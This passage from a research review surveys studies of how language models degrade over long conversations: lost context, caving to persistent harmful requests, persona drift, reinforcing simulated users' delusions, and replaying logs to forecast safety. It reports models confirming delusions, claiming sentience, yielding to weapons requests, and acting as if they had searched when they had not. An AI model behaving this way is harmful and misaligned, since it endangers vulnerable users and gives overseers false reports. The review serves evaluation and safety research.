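Repeating what the user had said recovered only part of the lost accuracy, which suggests that losing track of earlier messages doesn't fully explain the drop. On the four tasks tested, GPT-4o scored 93.0 in the full condition and 59.1 in the split one. Its score rose to 65.3 when the user repeated everything so far at each turn, and to 76.6, about halfway back, when the user instead restated everything in one extra message at the end. Real users seldom know which message will be their last, so the smaller gain is more realistic.

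The extra message at the end also helps identify the cause. It gives GPT-4o essentially the same information as the concatenated condition, where the model scored 90.9. The main difference is that the model also receives the earlier conversation, including its own premature answers, and it scores 14 points lower. This fits the context pollution that Huang and colleagues found in real conversations. In practice, users can ask for a summary of everything they have said so far and paste it into a new conversation.

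### When users change their minds

Real users also correct themselves and move on to related tasks. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested how newer models handle this. They ended each conversation with a benchmark question and worked backwards to construct the earlier turns. In those turns, the user might reveal a detail late, revise one (a restaurant in New York becomes a restaurant in Brooklyn), or switch tasks (from finding a restaurant to booking it). The final request is always the original question, so the benchmark's own checker can score the answer. The table shows the percentage of questions that GPT 5.5 answered correctly when each kind of change happened twice.

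| Conversation | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Late details only | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Revised details only | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Switched tasks only | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All three (six changes) | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

The drop in maths accuracy from 99.0% to 80.5% is large and was measured on 200 questions. The other columns use only 50 or 100 questions, so their percentages have a margin of error of roughly 8 to 11 points. Chance could explain why late details alone seem to hurt web search more than all three changes together.

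Late details are the closest equivalent to the split condition, and the newer model looks much better at handling them. GPT-4.1 lost half its score on database queries in the 2025 study, while GPT 5.5 lost 4 points out of 80. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different database questions and GPT 5.5 received only two late details. But two shards were enough to make GPT-4o unreliable, so there has probably been progress on this problem.

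Switching tasks remains difficult for models. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 to state what the user currently wanted, it was right 98% of the time after the user added two late details, but only 82% of the time after two switches. Telling GPT 5.5 the user's exact current request at every turn raised its database score after switches from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached with a single message.

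Some of the most dramatic results depend on the test's limits. GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to zero on software repair because it kept using up its 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on searching through files. That would be a problem for anyone working with such a limit, but it doesn't show that the model misunderstood the request.

### Holding to an answer under suggestion

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 models on multiple-choice medical questions spread over several turns, to imitate a patient who has read about several illnesses and suggests them one after another. The model first chooses between the right answer and one wrong answer. Each later turn offers another wrong answer and asks the model whether to keep its current answer or switch. A single switch to a wrong answer counts as a failure.

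On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the models averaged 57.4% when all the options appeared together and 41.0% when they appeared one after another. The researchers call this loss the "conversation tax". Part of the loss arises because a model that has to resist several suggestions has several chances to fail.

Losses also varied widely between models. Three Qwen 3 models account for more than half of the total loss, and without them the average loss on the licensing questions falls from 16.4 points to about 7.5. On the two other sets of questions, these three models ended at about 13%, close to the 12.5% a model would score by tossing a coin at each of three turns, so their losses may have a more basic cause than persuasion. GPT-5.2, one of the newest models in the study, lost only 0.8 to 2.5 points across the three sets.

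GPT-5.2 did much worse when no option was correct and it had to choose "none of the above" and keep rejecting wrong suggestions. It did so to the end on 69.5% of the licensing questions and about 49% of the questions in each of the other sets, whereas it had held on to a correct answer in 76% to 90% of cases.

Guo and colleagues describe GPT-5.2's abstention results as drops of 21 to 35 points. However, their tables list identical single-message scores for both versions of the test, for all 17 models and all three question sets. Those scores are almost certainly rates of choosing the right answer, not of abstaining, so the final rates are more trustworthy than the drops.

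The researchers also checked whether models switch to correct suggestions more often than to wrong ones. After rejecting one wrong suggestion on the licensing questions, GPT-5.2 accepted a correct one 93% of the time and another wrong one 4% of the time. On case reports from medical journals, it accepted 20% of the wrong suggestions, and the older GPT-4o accepted 53%.

The abstention test resembles a serious failure more closely than the other tests in this section do. Sharma and colleagues described users who brought Claude one suspicion after another, which Claude confirmed. A model that correctly rejects a user's first three theories about a neighbour but accepts the fourth has still failed that user.

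### Follow-up questions from real patients

For *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected exchanges between patients and verified medical professionals on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. They gave the patients' messages, in order, to five models. GPT-4o compared each reply with the professional's answer and scored it 0, 50 or 100.

GPT-5 averaged 75.2 on the first question, 64.3 on the second and 59.0 on the third. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell further, from 72.3 to 47.3. The scores then stopped falling, with GPT-5 averaging 61.4 on the fourth to sixth questions.

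Wrong answers also clustered. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer 38.6% of the time after another wrong answer, compared with 6.3% after a correct one. Some patients have harder cases, which would produce runs of wrong answers even if each reply were independent of the last, so the clustering does not by itself show that one mistake causes the next.

The researchers tested whether earlier mistakes cause later ones by replacing each model's earlier replies with the professionals' real ones. If so, scores should have risen. But GPT-5's score on the third question fell from 59.0 to 50.0, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B also did worse. Only Claude Haiku clearly improved, by 3.6 points. Munnangi and Savage conclude that most of the decline over later turns happens because follow-up questions are harder.

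That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of difficulty. The professionals' replies averaged 62 words and GPT-5's averaged 386, so the replacement also removed much text the model could have built on, and may have led it to write shorter answers that omitted something on the judge's checklist. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to assume that the conversation caused any decline from one turn to the next.

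### Code that stops working

In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave six models 542 small programming tasks, each followed by seven requests for changes such as checking inputs, storing earlier results or reorganizing the code. After every turn, they reran the original tests to check whether the original features still worked.

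In 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, something that had worked earlier no longer worked at the end. GPT-4o's code passed 90.2% of the tests after the first turn and 72.4% after the eighth. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure fell from 76.1% to 31.6%. These are again older models, from 2024 and 2025.

For most models, accuracy fell most at the second or third turn, when the user asked for input checks and support for more kinds of input. In a sample of 384 failures, more than half involved conflicts between new code and old requirements, and about a fifth involved forgetting an earlier requirement. The most common single problem was a new check that rejected inputs the program should have accepted. The programs also grew (GPT-4o's went from 9 lines to 85 on average), so some of the loss in accuracy was probably due to the program's complexity rather than the conversation's length.

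Models sometimes recovered in later turns. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 passed 24.7% of the tests after the third turn but 56.8% after the sixth. Scoring only the final turn would miss this kind of temporary failure, which matters little in a draft program but a great deal in medical advice that someone has already followed.

The most effective remedy was to run the old tests after each change and, if the results had worsened, return to the last working version and try again. This raised DeepSeek-V3's final score from 75.8% to 87.9%. Most serious failures have no equivalent remedy, because no set of automatic tests can show whether a reply has reinforced someone's delusion.

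### Agents that use tools

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tests how well models keep meeting a user's requests as a conversation continues. Its benchmark contains 2,620 problems in which a simulated user makes a vague request, answers any questions the model asks, and then makes two follow-up requests. The model being tested can look things up with software tools, and another model judges whether it fully met each request.

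Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the nine models, met 69.6% of requests but completed all three in only 39.8% of conversations. If successes were independent, it would have completed all three in about 34% (0.696 cubed). The higher actual rate means that failures cluster in some conversations, as they did with context pollution.

All nine models did worse on both follow-ups than on the opening request. Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on the opening request, 65.4% on the first follow-up and 68.6% on the second. But the follow-ups are different requests and may be harder. The judge also has no access to the tool results from earlier requests, so it may wrongly penalize a model for reusing them. For these reasons, Gholami and colleagues say that their results do not isolate a drop caused by the conversation itself.

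### Length without new demands

In most of these studies, later turns bring new information, new suggestions or harder questions. To measure the effect of length alone, a researcher has to ask the same question after different amounts of conversation. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *MIRAGE* with seven models, including GPT-5. They showed each model a few charts and screenshots, added filler conversation, and saved copies of the conversation at several lengths, up to about 80,000 tokens. They then asked the same 200 questions about the images at each length, using a fresh copy for each question so that no question could affect another.

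Performance did not follow a single downward curve as the filler grew. The pattern changed after compaction, when the software replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary to save space. Telling the models to look up the original material helped some of them identify the right source in long conversations before compaction, but made performance worse afterwards because the stored record had already lost detail.

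Neergaard and colleagues likewise found that accuracy usually held steady or improved after longer lead-ins. So a conversation can be very long without reducing accuracy much, provided that the earlier turns don't mislead the model and the software still retains them. A test that records only the number of turns would miss both conditions.

### Training that closes the gap

*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) shows that models can learn to avoid much of the loss. The model first learns from example conversations to hold off answering while information is missing and to ask for what it needs. Then one copy of the model receives all the shards in a single message while a second copy receives them over several turns, and training brings the second copy's probabilities for each token of the final answer close to the first copy's.

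The researchers measure how much of the original gap between single-message and multi-turn scores their training closes. If a model scores 80 with a single message and 40 over several turns, raising the second score to 70 closes 75% of the gap. On maths tasks, their method closed 75% to 100% of the gap for five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the models lost little of their single-message ability. After a little more training, the models also recovered most of their losses on database queries and tool use.

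The second stage does not use a stronger model as a teacher, so the small models must already have had most of the ability they needed. This agrees with the earlier finding that unreliability grows far more than aptitude falls.

The method may be less effective outside the test. Chen and colleagues used the same splitting procedure to make the training and test conversations, and in both the user eventually supplies everything the model needs, so waiting works very well. A real user might never mention the melting snowballs, and a model that kept asking whether there was anything else would annoy them.

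### Common errors in short conversations

Among these tests, only the filler conversations in *MIRAGE* run much beyond ten turns. Almost all the tests score replies against a known answer, a set of tests or a professional's reply. They are therefore good at measuring errors that occur in a tenth or a half of conversations. But Sharma and colleagues found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand Claude.ai conversations, and some groups of these cases ran to 100 or 200 exchanges.

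Running more of the same tests would not be enough to measure rare, serious failures. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure in each conversation, it would produce about 20 in the 200,000 conversations that Laban and Hayashi ran. Their scoring would record each one as an ordinary wrong answer, or as a success if the final sum happened to be right. Few people reveal a delusion while asking an arithmetic question, so serious failures are probably far rarer in such conversations than in the ones that matter.

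The causes may still overlap. A model that builds on its own wrong guess about Jay could build on its own endorsement of a conspiracy theory in much the same way, and training that fixes the first problem might help with the second. But a model can keep track of everything a user has said and use it to write better instructions for something dangerous. Measuring that kind of failure requires tests that give the model an opportunity to do harm.

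## How safe behaviour changes over a long conversation

A model that gets an arithmetic problem wrong has usually lost track of the problem, but a failure of conduct, such as encouraging a suicidal user, can happen even when the model has followed the conversation correctly. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) had chatbots rate a simulated user's distress before each reply. When a delusional user talked about self-harm or hurting others, the chatbots gave the intended rating, "moderate", in 88% to 99% of turns, but some of them seldom suggested that the user get help.

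A model's behaviour can get worse during a conversation in at least three ways. The model may give in to a user who keeps asking, drift from the character its developer trained it to play, or build on a false premise it has already accepted.

### Giving way to a persistent user

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Parisa Salmani and Peter Lewis, September 2026) measures how three open models respond to a user who keeps pursuing a harmful goal. The user sought either specialized medical advice that should come from a professional or dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of each model played the user, and a classifier called Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply safe or unsafe. Depth counts messages from both the user and the model, so "depth 101" is the model's 51st reply. The table shows the percentage of replies that the classifier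 labelled safe.

| Model | Goal | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

Most of the decline came early. The safe share fell by 39 to 57 percentage points between the first and sixth replies, and by only 16 to 23 points over the next 45 replies. The figures for the 51st reply come from 2,500 conversations per model and goal. Those for the first reply seem to come from 20 replies each, so a score of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as 86%. That uncertainty is far too small to explain the declines.

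After about 15 to 20 exchanges, the model's replies kept getting less safe even though the classifier labelled around half or more of the simulated user's messages safe, so the user wasn't simply becoming more aggressive. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and concessions influence later replies. But a harmless-looking follow-up can still pursue a harmful goal, and the classifier may rate the same reply as less safe in a hostile conversation. Salmani and Lewis didn't check the labels with human raters or a second classifier.

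These rates may not apply to leading models. The three models are small, and companies can add safeguards to their own products that a downloaded model lacks. Each model faced a copy of itself, so a stronger model would face a more capable opponent. In tests with simulated users who had delusions, three small open models confirmed the delusion more than ten times as often as GPT-5.5 did. The adversarial study is good evidence that a model can score well on the first turn and then decline steeply, but it doesn't give a rate for GPT-5.5 or for requests in general.

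### Drifting away from the assistant character

Developers train chat models to play a helpful, harmless assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the lists of numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes a token.

The researchers told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations for each role. They then subtracted the average across roles from the average for the model's normal replies. They call the resulting direction in activation space the assistant axis. Projecting a reply's activations onto this axis gives a single number, and a low number means the model is far from its usual character.

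GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models being tested stayed close to the assistant character when the topic was coding or writing. They drifted much further from it when a user worked through emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature.

The researchers tested whether distance from the assistant character matters by starting 2,750 conversations at different points along the axis and following each with 440 harmful questions. Models that started further from the assistant tended to give more harmful replies, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful replies than the angel even though both are about equally far from the assistant.

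Drift doesn't seem to depend on length alone. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in the change in position since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's earlier position. However, the same pattern could arise if a message mainly indicates whether the conversation is about therapy or code. A conversation in which Qwen began by playing a criminal gives better evidence that drift is reversible. After a series of ordinary practical questions, its activations returned to the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

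The researchers also tested a way to prevent drift, called activation capping. At selected layers, it changes the activation *h* as follows:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* is the assistant axis, scaled to length one, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the activation's position along it, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. The formula raises any position below *τ* to *τ* and leaves the others unchanged. On prompts that tell a model to play a harmful character, this capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability.

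Capping also changed how models replied in long conversations. In one, a user who believed he was awakening an AI mentioned that his family was worried, and Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen hedged and didn't reinforce the delusion, which is fairly direct evidence that the drift contributed to the failure. But this evidence comes from a handful of conversations chosen as examples, and Lu and colleagues did not test any leading model.

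### Simulated users with delusions

Several tests have a language model play someone with delusional beliefs. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes an early one, Spiral-Bench, which Sam Paech released in 2025. In it, Kimi K2 plays a trusting, easily influenced user in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. The Decoder reports that in the first results, GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86 points for safety and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4.

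*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) had models state their assumptions about the user during these conversations. Over the 20 turns, every model increasingly assumed that the user wanted emotional support and companionship. That assumption could be reasonable, but it could also lead a model to offer comfort when it should express doubt.

Most researchers run long-conversation tests through the API, which may not behave like the product people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and ChatGPT's website, and two people graded all 1,120 turns. Results differed greatly between the API and the website, and the same model's API results also changed over two months. A score from one interface on one date may therefore be a poor guide to what users experience.

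*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced three scores that later tests have reused: how far a reply confirms a delusion, how far it enables harm, and whether it directs the user towards help. In one of its 12-turn conversations, after the model first offered help, it kept doing so, more urgently as the user got worse. A model's earlier replies can therefore make its later ones safer as well as less safe.

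Aquilina and colleagues used these scores in a larger test with newer models. They based 30 fictional users on 40 reported cases and had another model play each user in 16-turn conversations. Each user had two versions, one delusional and one not. Both versions became increasingly distressed and ended by talking about self-harm or harming others, so comparing them shows how much the delusion itself changes a model's replies.

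Fewer than 5% of replies from GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed a delusion even slightly, compared with 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller open models. When users were distressed but not delusional, the rate was below 6% for every model. During the last four turns, OLMo-3-7B, one of the small models, directed the user to help at least once in 66% of the conversations without delusions but only 22% of those with them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 intervened more often when the user was delusional.

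The researchers suggest that small models fail by accepting one delusional claim after another. In delusional conversations, longer runs of acceptance correlated with fewer offers of help (−0.44). In the other conversations, longer runs of accepting the user's account correlated with slightly more offers (+0.26). These correlations support the explanation but don't prove it, since a model that is bad at handling delusions would both accept the claims and fail to offer help.

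### The same messages after different histories

A simulated user reacts to each reply, so two models soon end up in different conversations. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by giving five models the same conversation history. In that history, a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. GPT-5 Instant wrote the chatbot's replies, and by the end it called itself Anima and claimed to be conscious.

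The researchers then sent each model 12 test messages, such as one about stopping psychiatric medication. They sent each message with no history, after the first 50 turns with Lee, and after all 116. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours and four protective ones.

GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Gemini 3 Pro's score also rose. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history, and its increase fell just short of statistical significance. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became more protective as the history grew. A short test would therefore underestimate the danger of GPT-4o and miss some of the protection that Claude Opus 4.5 provides.

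This design uses a single invented history, usually with one reply per model and message, so another history might produce a different ranking. The longer version is also more delusional than the shorter one, so the results can't separate the effect of length from that of content.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real conversation histories instead. They took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 people who had reported psychological harm, and had newer models reply to each user message, given the real conversation up to that point. GPT-5.1 judged the replies. Each column in the table uses excerpts that the researchers selected for that behaviour, and the numbers are percentages of replies.

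| Model | Endorses a delusion | Presents itself as sentient | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o (run again) | 36.7 | 45.4 | 30.0 |
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 81.1 | 28.0 |

The original chatbots' rates are high partly because the researchers picked excerpts in which the behaviour was common. The lower rates when GPT-4o was run again therefore don't show that it improved. The comparison among the newer models is fairer. Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions about 50 times as often as GPT-5.4, so we can infer little about one leading model from another's good results.

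The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 more of the conversation that preceded each excerpt. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. To check whether this kind of change came from length or from the chatbot's earlier bad behaviour, they fitted a regression for each category of behaviour:

*y* = *α* + *β*₁(*N*/100) + *β*₂(*p*/0.1) + *ε*

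In this equation, *y* is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, *N* is the number of extra messages, and *p* is the share of the chatbot's earlier messages that show the same behaviour. The coefficient *β*₁ estimates the effect of 100 extra messages when *p* stays the same. The estimate was about +4 percentage points for delusional behaviour, +6 for claims of friendship, romance or a special bond, and −4 for discouraging harm. The effects on sycophancy and helping with harm were indistinguishable from zero.

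These results suggest that length matters even for a relatively safe model, but the regression controls for only one feature of the history. A hundred extra messages also bring more user distress, more delusional claims and more of the chatbot's other bad behaviour. All of these could influence the next reply, and the estimated effect of length would include much of their influence.

### Is length itself the cause?

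Longer conversations could contain more failures even if the risk at each turn stays the same, because they have more turns. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) illustrates this with a mathematical model. A simulated user starts with no opinion on a question and updates his belief rationally over 100 rounds with a chatbot whose level of sycophancy never changes. Across 10,000 conversations at each level, some users became confident in the truth and others became confident in a falsehood. With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became confident in a falsehood. A user can therefore become deluded over a long conversation even if the chatbot does not become more sycophantic.

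Measuring the failure rate at each turn helps, but it doesn't separate first failures from continuing ones. A model that has complied with a harmful request once may keep complying, so unsafe replies can become more common even if the chance of first complying stays constant. In the adversarial study, Llama-3.2-3B's share of safe replies on the weapons goal fell from 100% to 61% over five replies, losing about 9% of its remaining value with each reply. If conversations had kept failing at that rate and never recovered, the 51st reply would have been safe in fewer than 1% of them. It was safe in 44%, so either the chance of first complying fell or many conversations recovered. Telling these apart requires recording when each conversation first fails, which is the starting point for time-to-failure models.

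Troubled users may also talk for longer, which may be one reason the romantic conversations in Moore and colleagues' logs were so long. Someone in a crisis might talk to a chatbot all night, and the crisis could cause both the conversation's length and the dangerous exchange.

The same problem affects the *DelusionEval* result on self-harm. The figure for 350 extra messages includes only excerpts that had at least 350 messages before them, while the starting figure of 30.0% also includes excerpts from shorter conversations. Some of the rise could therefore come from comparing different conversations. *DelusionEval* reports a comparison on a fixed set of excerpts for delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm. The self-harm excerpts also come from only six people.

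Length and risk can be even more closely linked in test sets. Mishra and colleagues examined CoSafe, a collection of 1,800 test conversations, and found that every conversation labelled as gradually accumulating risk had three user messages, while every other conversation had one. A detector could therefore get a perfect score just by counting user messages. Their own benchmark avoids this by pairing each risky conversation with a harmless one of the same length.

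A better experiment would send a model the same final message after histories that vary in length and content independently. Suppose the model failed after 2% of short ordinary histories, 3% of long ordinary ones, 10% of short delusional ones and 25% of long delusional ones. Length would then add 1 percentage point to the failure rate in ordinary conversations and 15 in delusional ones.

That result would not show whether the model failed because the delusional history was longer or because it contained more delusional material. The researchers could test this by padding the short delusional history with ordinary conversation until it was as long as the long one. If the failure rate stayed near 10%, the cause would be the extra delusional material. They could also keep the user's messages but replace the chatbot's agreement with polite disagreement, which would show how much the model's own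 earlier replies matter. Each version would need many sampled replies.

None of these studies runs the whole experiment, but some cover parts of it. Aquilina and colleagues kept the length at 16 turns and changed only whether the user was delusional, which made a very large difference to the small models. Changing how quickly the user's distress grew made almost no difference. In *MIRAGE*, ordinary filler did not steadily reduce accuracy, although that test did not measure conduct. The evidence that content matters is therefore much stronger than the evidence that length matters by itself.

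A drawback of fixed histories is that another model wrote the earlier replies. A safer model might have steered the conversation elsewhere long before the final message. In the balanced version of Aquilina and colleagues' test, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 was directing 67% of delusional users to help by the fifth turn, so it would seldom produce a long history of unchallenged delusions. To measure how often a model gets into such a conversation, testers have to let it write all its own replies.

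## Obtaining long conversations to test on

Someone or something must supply the user's side of a test conversation. Testers can study logs of real conversations, have a new model write the next reply in an old conversation, follow a fixed script, let a second language model play the user, pay people to talk to the model, or run an automated search for messages that make the model fail.

| Source | Main cost | Realism | What the share of failures measures | When to choose it |
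|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged conversations | Access to private data | Highest | The real rate, for the model that wrote the replies | After release |
| Real history, new last reply | Access, plus one reply per history | High, except for the earlier replies | Roughly the real rate per turn | Before replacing a similar model |
| Fixed script | Writing and checking | Depends on the writer | The rate on those scripts | To compare models on equal terms |
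| Simulated user | Two model calls per turn | Moderate, often too cooperative | The rate for an invented mix of users | To test many whole conversations |
| Paid testers | Hours per long conversation | Real people playing a role | The rate on the assigned tasks | To check a simulator |
| Automated search | Thousands of queries per behaviour | Often low | How well the search works | To find failures and fix them |

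### Logs of real conversations

Logs are the most realistic source because nobody staged the conversations. A company can estimate a failure rate directly from a random sample of its own logs, as Sharma and colleagues did for Claude. But any failures in the logs have already happened to real people. The rate also applies only to the model that took part in the conversations, so this method can't measure a model that hasn't been released yet and has no logs.

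Outside researchers can use public collections such as WildChat. But WildChat's users agreed to have their conversations published, which someone in a crisis may be less willing to do.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used old ChatGPT logs to test new OpenAI models. They picked a user message at random, kept the conversation up to that point and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

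The researchers sampled turns rather than conversations, so they measured a failure rate per turn. A conversation with 200 turns is 100 times as likely to supply a test case as one with two. The failure rate per conversation also depends on how failures cluster within conversations, which can't be determined from a single reply to each history.

After each release, Williams and colleagues compared their estimates with real traffic. For GPT-5.4, they had forecast 5.5 self-harm failures per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 3.7. For violent wrongdoing, both rates were 15.9. For emotional reliance, however, the forecast was 10.6 and the real rate was 32.1. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts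 did so in 7.

Replays can therefore show which problems are likely to grow, but their estimates of how common a problem will be can be off by a factor of three or more.

Sets of replayed conversations are also too small to catch the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of 1 million conversations would have at most about a 10% chance of including such a failure.

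### The new model never steers

In a replay, another model wrote all the earlier replies. Let *h* be a conversation history and *f*(*h*) the probability that the new model's next reply fails after it. If *P*(*h*) is how often that history occurs with the old model, and *Q*(*h*) how often it would occur with the new one, then:

replayed rate = Σ *P*(*h*) *f*(*h*)

real rate = Σ *Q*(*h*) *f*(*h*)

*P* and *Q* are nearly the same for opening messages, since the user has not yet read a reply. By turn 50, after 49 replies from the old model, they may differ greatly.

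Suppose that in 1% of long conversations with the old model, the user is deluded by turn 50, and that the new model affirms the delusion in 10% of those. The replay gives a failure rate of 0.1%, regardless of how many of the new model's own conversations would reach that point. If the new model challenges users early on, so that only 0.2% of its own conversations get that far, the real rate is 0.02%. If it is more flattering than the old model and 3% get that far, the real rate is 0.3%.

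Williams and colleagues measured this effect by running GPT-5.4 on histories from GPT-5.2 and on histories from GPT-5.4 itself. The difference between the two sets of histories caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5. The largest errors came from differences between the test setup and the live product. One example is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2.

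This is reassuring for a company replacing a model with its close successor. It is weaker evidence about harms that develop slowly, because the graders labelled only the last reply and because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 may influence people in similar ways. A model from another company might influence them quite differently.

Continuing the conversation after the replayed history should help in principle. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several more turns in preliminary experiments, but their estimates did not meaningfully improve.

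Researchers without access to a company's logs can also run replays, using public conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated the test on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which date from 2023 and 2024 and contain replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The estimates were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using them to predict which of two models would do better gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The estimates are useful when private logs are unavailable, but they are a poor basis for a precise claim about a new model.

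### Fixed scripts

A script gives every model the same conversation, so differences between the models' results can't come from the user. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) contains 209 Chinese test conversations of 12 to 76 turns. In one, the user mentions cat hair on the couch, talks about skincare, television and yoga for dozens of turns, and then asks for ten easy flowers to keep at home. A model that no longer takes the cat into account may recommend lilies, which are poisonous to cats.

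Ye and colleagues had access to real failures from a large Chinese chatbot but used them only to identify six recurring causes. They considered raw logs impossible to control or reproduce, and too tangled to show why a model had failed. For their scripted test conversations, they first decided on the correct answer and the scoring, then added from 5 to more than 40 irrelevant turns and checked that none of these changed the answer.

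Ye and colleagues kept 209 of 1,340 candidate tasks, partly because those tasks were difficult and separated good models from bad ones. GPT-5.5, the best of the 22 configurations tested, met every requirement in 41.1% of its responses. Because of how the tasks were selected, this result doesn't show how often it fails in ordinary long conversations.

A script's author also has to decide whether to write the model's earlier replies in advance. Doing so creates the same problem as a replay. Scripting only the user's messages lets the model write its own replies, but the user can't react to them and may, for example, thank the model for advice it has just refused to give.

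### How simulated users differ from real ones

A simulated user reacts to what the model writes, so the model's replies can change the course of the conversation. The simulator is also cheap enough to run thousands of times. But its reactions have to resemble a person's, and several studies have found that they often don't.

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, took about 1,000 real conversations in which people spent at least four turns on one task. The conversations came from WildChat and LMSYS, another public collection. They had seven simulators attempt the same tasks with a chatbot. Most were ordinary models told to act as "a human user" or as a character suited to the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. The exception was UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages.

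| User | Average turns | Words per turn | Feedback gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 7.0 | 21 | – |
| UserLM | 7.4 | 12 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 7.0 | 60 | 45.4 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 4.3 | 72 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 5.0 | 131 | 27.5 |
| GPT-5.2, tailored character | 7.0 | 300 | 27.3 |

The feedback gap is the total variation distance between the mix of reactions (such as praise, complaints and requests to try again) from simulated users and the mix from real users. A gap of 45.4 means 45.4% of the simulator's reactions would have to change category to match those of real users. The simulators gave far more praise than people did. They also volunteered more about their relationships and plans, so the chatbot had less to find out.

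When GPT-5.2 played a tailored character, it wrote 14 times as much per turn as real people did. A model can respond more easily to 300 clear words about a problem than to 21 words with a typo.

Liu, Yun and colleagues also compared how long people and simulators talked about each of 16 topics. For the six prompted simulators, the correlation between real and simulated lengths ranged from −0.28 to 0.33, so their conversation lengths were a poor guide to which topics keep people talking. The correlation for UserLM was 0.66, but it had an advantage because it was trained on WildChat, the source of some of the real conversations.

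*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* shows how such differences affect a measured failure rate. The same customer-service agent failed 36.4% of tasks with real people but 22.2% with the simulator that produced the lowest rate, which is about 40% too low. Short messages made up 29% of the people's turns but only 1% of GPT-4o's when it simulated the user, and 15% of the people's turns were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's.

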